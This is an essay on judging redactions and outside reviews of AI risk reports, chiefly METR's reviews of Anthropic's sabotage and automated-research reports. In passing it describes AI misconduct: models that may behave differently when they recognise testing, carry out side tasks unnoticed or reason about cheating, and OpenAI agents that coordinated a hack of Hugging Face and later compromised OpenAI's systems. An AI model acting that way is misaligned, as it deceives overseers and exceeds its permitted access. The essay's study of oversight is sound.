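Well-described tests and fair comparisons don't help readers judge a passage that the developer has blacked out. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic also asked it to judge the redactions by four criteria. The same four now appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic wrote them for reviewers who can see the hidden text, but other readers can apply part of each.

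### The four tests

The scope of the redactions is how much the developer removed and from which parts of the report. Any reader can count the marked redactions and note which claim each one falls under. Five redactions in a description of office security would matter less than one in the argument that a model has no harmful goals. Readers can't rule out unmarked redactions, but a reviewer who has both versions can check for them. METR confirmed in 2025 that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gave the public some assurance that nothing had been removed from the rest of the text.

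The reviewer also asks whether the developer's stated reason for withholding text fits what the text says. A reader who can't see the text can compare the reason with the subject of the surrounding paragraphs. Public safety is a plausible reason for hiding details of gaps in monitoring, but a strange one for hiding the results of a staff survey. If the developer or a competitor has already published the same kind of detail, the case for secrecy is weak.

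A developer's reason for withholding information may be true but still not good enough, so the balancing test weighs the developer's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. Outsiders can't measure how much disclosure would harm the developer, but they can ask whether a less revealing version, such as a range instead of an exact figure, would have been enough. They should also count everything the public would gain from disclosure. Cotra (2026), giving her own views rather than METR's, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgment. If she is right, publishing a method has some value even when it wouldn't change anyone's opinion of the model in question, because other researchers can learn from it.

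Hidden text is material if it matters to the conclusion. A reader can check this by rereading the argument without the redacted passage. If a claim the conclusion depends on has no other support, the claim stays unresolved until someone who has seen the passage vouches for it.

Anthropic's wording of the materiality test is too narrow because it covers only redactions that are material to a reviewer's disagreements with the report. A reviewer may also agree with a conclusion because of something the public can't see, and readers then have to take that agreement on trust. Reviewers should report both cases, as METR did in 2025.

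### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but was finding that ability increasingly difficult to rule out (Anthropic, 2026). It had promised to write sabotage reports so that it would not have to rely on that judgement alone.

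METR read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March, with five redactions, each marked by a footnote.

Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for withholding four of the passages. METR accepted all four labels, although one passage contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. (Anthropic's current policy puts both under the same heading.) Anthropic cited public safety for the fifth passage, which METR would have changed to "public safety and operational security". The correction is small, but it shows that Anthropic was protecting its own operations as well as the public.

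METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little more about the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside, but it did not say which passage, so readers don't know what to ask for. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections concerned evidence that was largely public. One was that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it for harmful goals and behave differently. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

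Anthropic relied mainly on a survey for that limit. It wrote in the risk report that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Anyone could have found the discrepancy by comparing the two documents, since both were public.

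### What Anthropic told METR in private

Omissions from the risk report left a larger gap than the redactions did. METR asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points, and several of the answers affected METR's assessment but did not appear in the report.

| Subject | What Anthropic told METR | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tasks used in training reward power-seeking | More results from automated scans and a human review, and that one scan had failed on 4% of the tasks | Reduced a significant objection to a minor one |
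| Why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research | The cause of the change | Withdrew a minor objection |
| Whether the model reasons openly about cheating on impossible tasks | That it generally does | Withdrew a minor objection |
| The model's score on a test of doing side tasks without attracting attention | That the experiment had faults and the true score was probably lower | Slightly less worried about the model, slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments |
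| How far Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 | Details of changes in scale and training | Doubted that the older model's behaviour was strong evidence about the new one |

METR marked the places where private answers had affected its view, so the public at least knows that these answers exist and, in some cases, what they were. The reason the model became more willing to help with safety research is still private. METR also said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the report.

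The four tests would not have covered it anyway, because they apply only to text that a developer puts in the full report and removes from the public version. If a developer leaves a sensitive fact out of both versions and reveals it only to a reviewer who asks, it has no redaction to mark or justify. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much the public can't see. Nothing suggests that Anthropic left anything out to keep its redactions few, and it deserves credit for answering so many questions.

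The private answers also make METR's grades harder to interpret, because METR had information that readers of the public report lack. METR rated the information "sufficient" for all 14 claims it graded on that measure. One was Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. Without the private answers about training tasks, METR would have kept a significant objection to that claim, which by its own definitions would have lowered the grade.

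Reviewers could close most of this gap by applying the four tests to every private answer that changes their assessment. Some answers can go into the report. In one case Anthropic added the missing information to the March version, and METR dropped the objection.

Other revisions in March led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the earlier version, dated 11 February, because it covers the report as METR first received it. That review also better shows the quality of Anthropic's reasoning before outsiders commented on it.

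Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not. The only redaction was to one minor objection, which METR reworded to reveal less about the changes since Opus 4.5. By October the terms had improved. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic says it can no longer veto METR's findings and can only require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

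### The 2025 pilot

The redactions mattered more in the pilot, which covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, though METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes them as relatively small. Anthropic removed details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. It said it did so to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed with both reasons and found the balance reasonable.

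But METR considered some of the redacted details important to its assessment. They included details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) used to train Opus 4. The estimate helped METR accept that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR also used redacted information to judge that the report's conclusion applied to Opus 4.1.

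METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details, but recommended that it summarise them. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared the compute estimate and some details of how the two models differed. Readers could therefore see what kind of evidence was missing and which of METR's conclusions depended on it. They learned much less about some of the private answers in 2026.

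The pilot also relied on private evidence. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected the conclusions to depend on. METR could not publish the answers, but it published the checklist, so readers at least know what it asked.

METR judged the redactions reasonable in both sabotage reviews, but that is no reason to assume later ones will be. In November 2026, thezvi quoted a METR statement about a different investigation, into how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. Redactions in that case kept from the public some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

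### When Anthropic must obtain a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic was considering another update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report from early November, so it is worth checking for a newer version.

The policy lists four reasons for redacting a risk report:

- legal duties, including contracts with third parties
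- intellectual property, including other confidential business information
- public safety
- personal privacy

The list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic can redact for other reasons. It must note each redaction in the public version and try to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general. Version 3.4 introduced the disclosure requirement, but Anthropic says its previous risk report already met it. Anthropic must also follow any legal rules on redaction that apply.

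Anthropic must get an external review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk, so that readers of the public version can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with it.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

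Requiring both conditions makes some sense. Readers can judge a lightly redacted report for themselves, and a mistake about a weaker model will usually do less harm. Anthropic also describes external review as an experiment that does not yet have well-established organisations or procedures.

The capability condition concerns only AI research. Anthropic could redact a report on biological weapons so heavily that no outsider could judge it, and it would still not have to obtain a review unless a model had also crossed the research threshold. This is a serious weakness in the rule, because good reasons for secrecy are especially common in biology. Anthropic has done more than the rule requires. It let METR review the Opus 4.6 report, and according to Reuters, SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

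Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets the two conditions. The Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps govern the company) can each declare a report significantly redacted. This is better than requiring all four to agree. But the officer and the chief executive also approve the report, so they have a reason to see its redactions as minor.

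Anthropic points out that the many employees who read the unredacted report can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Version 3.4 weakened this check by requiring Anthropic to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The Trust is a stronger check, because since April 2026 it has been able to request a review even when neither condition applies, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But a review it requests may be private, in which case the public learns little from it.

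Outsiders can test part of the definition of "significantly redacted", because that part depends on what a reader of the public version can assess. If they set out the argument and find that all the support for an essential claim has been withheld, they have good grounds to call the report significantly redacted.

The capability condition became harder to apply in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

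As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic now has a highly capable model. The policy applies that term to individual models, and a doubling in the speed of progress is not a property of any one model. Read literally, the policy would let Anthropic cross the threshold without having a highly capable model, and so without needing a review. That would defeat the purpose of the rule. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and should clarify this before the next one, due by about February 2027.

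### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

AI companies also have shared guidance on what to withhold when reporting biological evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, developed *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) from discussions with experts. The guidance divides the information by who should see it.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
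|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | General methods, participants' expertise, a harmless example question, main results, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and some vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation |
| Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, sometimes including government agencies | Weaknesses in a specific model, training data, private test questions |

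The tiers help readers judge whether a redaction is reasonable. A developer that withholds a study's limitations or the performance of its human participants is hiding something its own industry body thinks it should publish. Withholding a full description of the threat is normal, and readers can ask instead which trusted outsiders have seen it.

The Forum's guidance puts detailed interpretation in the trusted tier, including how a developer uses a stand-in test to judge real harm. A developer could therefore publish its scores, withhold most of the reasoning that links them to real harm, and still follow the guidance. OpenAI's viral-shell test is such a stand-in, and OpenAI could cite the guidance to defend how little it explained about the threshold.

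Some experts want developers to disclose more whenever they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that outsiders need details of the tests to check the claim, and that these details are less hazardous if the tests found no such ability. OpenAI made this kind of claim about Astra's biological abilities.

Experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods. Many wanted them to, but the Forum did not find enough agreement to put the methods in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers could publish general techniques or the hours they spent, which would at least help readers tell a serious attempt from a token one.

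For many items, the right tier depends on the result. For example, developers should normally name the models they tested, but not if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Withholding the name is sensible in a single case, but if developers regularly name every model except the dangerous ones, an attacker could guess why a name is missing. Developers can reduce this problem by deciding what to publish before they see the results, and by sometimes withholding harmless details too.

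The Forum also suggests that developers can share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Other redactions could have expiry dates too, since an unreleased training method may be worth much less to a competitor after a year.

### A model redaction note

A developer can help readers apply the four tests by putting a short note beside each redaction. The note should identify what exists, what role it plays in the argument, why the developer is withholding it and who has seen it. Here is an example from an invented developer, based on the kind of compute estimate that METR found material in 2025:

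> We have withheld one paragraph and one table from this section. They contain our estimate of how much more effective compute we used to train Model B than Model A. We use the estimate to argue that Model B is not dramatically more capable than Model A. Our overall argument depends on this claim, and without the estimate, the claim would depend entirely on the test results in the previous section. We are withholding the exact figure because competitors could use it to estimate our costs, but the increase was less than tenfold. The outside reviewer named in the appendix read the full text on 4 May and is free to state publicly whether it supports our claim. We will reconsider this redaction within 12 months.

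The most valuable part of this note is the account of the estimate's role, because readers can't always infer that role from the surrounding text. A developer might be tempted to understate the role, so the reviewer must be free to contradict the note. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has secured part of this freedom from OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms of a pilot under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence behind its conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

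The note should also identify which reviewer read each passage. Anthropic's policy allows the company to divide a report among several reviewers as long as at least one of them sees each part. Anthropic could then truthfully say that outsiders had reviewed the whole report, even if no single outsider had read all of it.

A developer can use the same format when it answers an objection privately. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic could have added that it had told METR why the model was more willing to help with safety research, and that this had settled a minor objection. It could also have given its reason for not publishing the explanation.

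If naming the subject of a withheld passage would expose a weakness in the developer's defences, the developer can leave the subject out of the note and still identify the claim that depends on the passage and the reviewer who checked it.

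## Reading an outside review of evidence the public cannot see

An outsider who reviews material that a developer withheld can judge whether the developer's conclusion is right, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the developer described that evidence accurately. Most people ask about the first judgment, but the other two matter as much. A reviewer can agree with the conclusion and still find that the evidence doesn't support it, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

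METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, gives all three. It covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI models taking over research and development, which could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power or let AI escape human control. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR agreed with the rating, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it and found that Anthropic had misreported an answer in a staff survey. A news report could have mentioned only the agreement or only the criticism and still been accurate.

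### How METR graded the argument

METR graded five claims using labels that are easy to misread. "Adequacy of information" covers only whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, so METR could rate a claim "Sufficient" and still think the evidence was far too weak. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. "Agree" means METR thinks the claim has strong support from the report "or from other sources", so METR can agree with a claim that the report barely supports.

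Three of the five claims make up the core of Anthropic's argument.

| Claim | Analytical rigor | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

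METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but was not sure that the second followed from the first, mainly because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. For example, if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could be far faster even if people still chose the direction.

Anthropic used AI research as a proxy for other fields because it understands AI research best. METR also wanted an argument that AI research would give early warning about those fields. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons. Its agreement about research "in any domain" is therefore weaker than its agreement about AI research.

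METR's finding of no "critical" issues is weaker praise for the report than it sounds. METR defines a critical issue as one severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's conclusion, which it already had other reasons to accept. It explains that without those reasons, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers were not good enough.

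### Why the case rested on a survey

Anthropic would normally have used tests to rule out the dangerous ability, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on them. It scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. On another set, it reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey.

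By Anthropic's account, none of the 16 technical staff in this survey believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and scaffolding (the software around the model). Anthropic had included people from general research channels and maintenance roles to make the sample more representative. Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and had too little context about the organisation to set priorities.

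Outsiders could see from the system card that an employee survey was thin support for the decision to go ahead. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi responded to Anthropic's use of the survey with "Yikes", but he still thought the company was right to release the model under its existing safeguards. He judged the evidence separately from the release, without any private access.

### What "under 50%" can show

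The lowest answer staff could choose on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 40%.

If all 16 employees are sincere, they will all tick "under 50%" whether each of them privately puts the chance at 1% or at 40%. The result is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the survey cannot help a reader tell a very low chance from a fairly high one. Surveying 1,600 people would not change this. METR rated the sample size a minor issue and the missing lower options a significant one, which seems right.

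The original answers were less reassuring, because five of the 16 first chose something other than "under 50%". If those five meant a chance of at least 50%, the group's average was at least about 16%, even if the other eleven thought the chance was zero. Anthropic says some of the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, and others became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. If so, 16% isn't a reliable minimum, but the final answers still allow an average anywhere from zero to nearly 50%.

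Anthropic can reasonably argue that replacing an entry-level researcher is a much lower bar than automating all of its research, and that even full automation might not lead to catastrophe. A 40% chance of the lesser ability could therefore be compatible with a very low risk. But for the risk to be under 1%, the chance of a catastrophe given that ability would have to be below 2.5%, and Anthropic did not argue for a figure like that. It attributed the very low risk to the limits of the model's abilities, and the survey was its main evidence for those limits.

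METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage. This would make the answers more informative but would not make them accurate. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it sceptical that people judge such effects well. It especially doubted that staff could estimate the most that a model they had barely used might achieve with better tools.

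The survey shows signs of the same problem. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Differences between jobs must explain some of that spread, but probably not all 16 people were measuring the same thing well. The median was 100%, a doubling. Even if that is too high, it supports METR's point that AI might speed up research a great deal before it can replace a researcher.

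### What access revealed

METR read the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report, and some results from Anthropic's internal monitoring of whether AI was speeding up its research. The table compares the public account of the survey with what METR learned in private.

| Subject | Public account | What METR learned |
|---|---|---|
| The key question | Whether the chance was over 50% with "scaffolding and tooling improvements" | The improvements were only "modest", and no answer was lower than "under 50%" |
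| The survey's purpose | A measure of what the model could do | Its title and opening line told staff that it would help rule Anthropic's next safety level in or out |
| The follow-up | Anthropic had gone back to five people | It did so by direct message, and only to people whose answers implied more risk |
| The result | None of the 16 believed the model met the threshold | One of the five never directly answered the question |

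The public could have worked out METR's most serious objection without seeing the unpublished evidence, because Anthropic had disclosed the 50% cut-off. But they could not tell whether Anthropic had collected more precise answers and then summarised them. METR established that the key question did not offer more precise options.

The public could not see the problems with the survey's wording. Anthropic put the key question in a table that asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing, like the survey's title and opening line, might lead staff to understate what the model could do. It rated the wording as a whole a minor issue, and did not think it inappropriate for Anthropic to tell people what the survey was for.

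Following up only one kind of answer can also bias a survey, even if no one is pressured. Suppose six people misread the question, and as a result three answer "likely" and three answer "unlikely". If the company checks only the "likely" answers, it corrects the three mistakes that made the model look more capable and leaves the three that made it look less capable. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning everyone, or a random few from each group. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pushed anyone hard to change their answer, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

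Access helped Anthropic too. It gave METR an analysis of how its staff used the model, results from a capabilities index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but still not enough to show that it was very low. It also found that Anthropic's summaries of the survey and of its monitoring were generally consistent with what it received in private. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of the risk report. (Anthropic had the power to veto the review, but it published in full.)

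### The missing answer

Anthropic told METR that the employee who never answered directly "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may well be right about what the employee meant, but that justifies asking again or reporting 15 answers, not counting a sixteenth "no". METR proposed saying that one participant did not answer directly and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

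The correction barely changes the evidence, because 15 uninformative answers are about as good as 16. It matters more for how far readers can trust Anthropic's other summaries. Anthropic's statement was simple and appeared in both the risk report and the system card, yet nobody outside the company could have known it was wrong. One error does not suggest that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, especially as it gave METR the information that exposed the mistake. But even a reader who knew Anthropic's record would not have expected it, because in its sabotage review two months earlier, METR had rated the information "sufficient" for every claim it graded on that measure.

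METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April, and the other assumes that Anthropic will correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest". Without "modest", the result looked stronger than it was, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think large ones would.

METR dropped its objection to how Anthropic had presented the evidence, assuming those corrections were made, but its other two verdicts stayed the same. Rewording can fix a misleading description, but the survey's lowest option was "under 50%", so its results could not prove a very low risk however they were described.

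METR recommends reading the original review. METR based the updated review on the text it expected the revised risk report to contain, so anyone relying on the updated review should check that the public report includes both corrections. METR has said it will publish another review if the revised report differs from what it expected in ways that materially affect its opinions.

### Where METR's agreement came from

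METR agreed with Anthropic largely because of evidence outside the risk report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 on software tasks, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

In its summary, METR says it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence, but later in the review it says only that it would probably not have had enough evidence to fully agree. The second wording is better because most of METR's objections show that the survey doesn't support the claim, which could still be true. Someone with only Anthropic's survey should have been unsure whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

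The months of public use are fairly good evidence about AI research. Many skilled people had the model and strong reasons to build better tools for it, and a success would have been hard to keep secret. The survey had also asked about a three-month period, most of which had passed by the time METR finished, so METR could partly check the forecast against what had happened. Public use is much weaker evidence about weapons research, because anyone who succeeded would try to hide it. A company that automated its own research might also keep that secret.

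This evidence from public use shows that Anthropic's decision to release the model probably turned out well, but it cannot show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for the decision, because none of it existed at the time. A regulator checking whether a company assesses risk competently should give the company little credit for a conclusion that other people's evidence later supported.

An agreement based on outside evidence also may not apply to the next model. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview. A new model has no record of public use on its release date, and a model that a company uses only internally never gets one. Independent tests can stop working too. Soon after this review, METR could not robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. If Anthropic had run the same survey on a stronger model and got the same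 answers, METR would have had the same objections and possibly no outside evidence to outweigh them.

Outside evidence can also make a conclusion less reassuring even when the developer's own argument has not changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but wanted the rating to reflect the added uncertainty.

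Anthropic included a review by Claude in the August report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. A reviewer with that access could help with the third verdict by comparing the company's summaries with the original records, and it might catch a miscounted survey answer. But readers should not count this as an outside review, since Anthropic made the reviewer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but had not done so.

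Organisations that test models themselves often assess the model but not the developer's reasoning. SecureBio, for example, runs its own biological tests on models before release. If it finds that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that doesn't mean it has checked the developer's argument that the model is safe. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. A developer that quotes a favourable test result in its risk report should make clear whether the tester also read the report.

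Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research is consistent with METR's agreement about Opus 4.6. Anthropic based the statement on its overall rate of progress, and METR had warned in May that the February report did not account for how far AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

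## Checking the reviewer's access, independence and freedom to publish

METR caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had given it private details of the survey. The public heard about the mistake because Anthropic did not use its power to veto the review. A reviewer with less access, or a less tolerant developer, could have published something that looked just as thorough. Readers therefore need to know the terms on which a reviewer worked. They should ask:

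- Who chose the reviewer, and who paid?
- What could the reviewer see, and for how long?
- Who could edit the review or stop its publication?
- Is the reviewer free to say that the developer removed something?
- What would the reviewer lose by displeasing the developer?

Some reviewers volunteer this information. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. Under this standard, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but gave it four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and a reader who saw only its name in a system card would not have known this.

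### An adviser that had not read the reports

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared most of the aircraft's safety case for Britain's Ministry of Defence. A second company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser and had supported signing off BAE's work.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an investigation for the government by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and had not told its customer how many remained. One of these hazards was fire around a hot-air duct, the most likely source of the fire that destroyed the aircraft. QinetiQ had supported the sign-off without reading any of BAE's reports.

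QinetiQ was a separate company with plenty of relevant expertise, so it would have passed a simple check of its independence. Asking which documents it had read and how many hazards were still open when it signed would have exposed the problem.

Readers can ask the same questions about an AI review. METR answers the first one well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, lists the private evidence METR used, including what it carried over from its earlier review of Anthropic. METR also recorded that it had interviewed key employees for its 2025 pilot review.

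### The terms of five engagements

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both safety non-profits.

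That same summer, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test its system for monitoring agents. Soni and Mehraj describe the pilot's terms in Reuters. The table compares both engagements with METR's May review of Anthropic and two autumn arrangements that Reuters and thezvi describe.

| Engagement | Access | Developer's control over the text | Can reviewers disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
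| METR's review of Anthropic, May 2026 | Private survey details, internal documents and answers to questions | General veto, not used | METR said Anthropic had requested none |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face hack, August 2026 | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Yes, in a summary statement |
| METR and Redwood pilot inside OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Code, documentation and some technical staff | Public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | No |
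| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, narrowly defined redactions | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

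METR and Redwood had very different amounts of freedom in two engagements with the same company in the same summer. Even a reader who trusts a reviewer therefore has to look up the terms of each engagement.

In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, which relays a CNBC report, says the evaluators explained that they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency. Withholding the full report is reasonable for a security test, since it could help an attacker. But the summary is weak support for a public argument that OpenAI's monitoring works. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so outsiders don't know how many problems are still open, as with the Nimrod.

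The Hugging Face investigation supports firmer conclusions, but only about what the agents did in the week it covered. OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the investigators answered seven specific questions. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI investigated the hack and planned to prevent another. Their report therefore provides almost no evidence of how well OpenAI responded.

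Time on site also mattered. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Until then, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word the agents often used, was a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name. They would have published this mistake if they had finished on the original schedule, even though nobody had deceived them.

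### Vetoes and edits

A developer's veto over publication does not make a published favourable review any less accurate. Suppose a reviewer would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the developer publishes every favourable review and blocks every unfavourable one, a dangerous model still has a 20% chance of receiving a favourable published review.

A developer's veto over publication makes the published reviews weaker evidence, because readers never see the unfavourable reviews it blocks and a reviewer who fears a veto may soften its criticism. The developer can also hire several reviewers and publish only a favourable review, which weakens the evidence in the same way as running ten tests and announcing one. Readers of a favourable review should therefore ask how many other reviewers the developer hired.

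METR's May review is easier to trust in this respect because it was critical. Anthropic could have stopped METR from saying that its evidence was inadequate, but it didn't. That is fairly good evidence about how Anthropic used its veto on this occasion, but not about how it would treat a finding that threatened a major release.

Developers can influence a review without removing any facts. Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They say "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redacting, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

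This admission deserves credit. It also means we can rely on the report's factual claims about the agents more than on its tone or its praise for OpenAI's openness. A company should be able to correct a reviewer's factual mistakes, but readers can't tell how much a change of emphasis has altered their impression unless they see the earlier draft.

### When a reviewer cannot mention a redaction

The Hugging Face report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the text says so. The investigators and OpenAI first tried to agree on how to word the description of each redaction. If they had failed to agree on an important one, the opening statement would have said that something was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement.

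A statement like this is informative only because the reviewer was free to say the opposite. In the pilot inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, so readers can't infer anything from the fact that they mentioned none. Both said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

As worded, the statement also covers only information that is important to the investigators' conclusions. Other information can still matter a great deal to a question they were not asked, such as whether OpenAI should have noticed the agents sooner.

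OpenAI's limit on quotations shows how to withhold text openly. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish only thirty. They paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can tell where the exact words are missing.

### The dispute of October 2026

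In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

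Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until it had established a working relationship with them.

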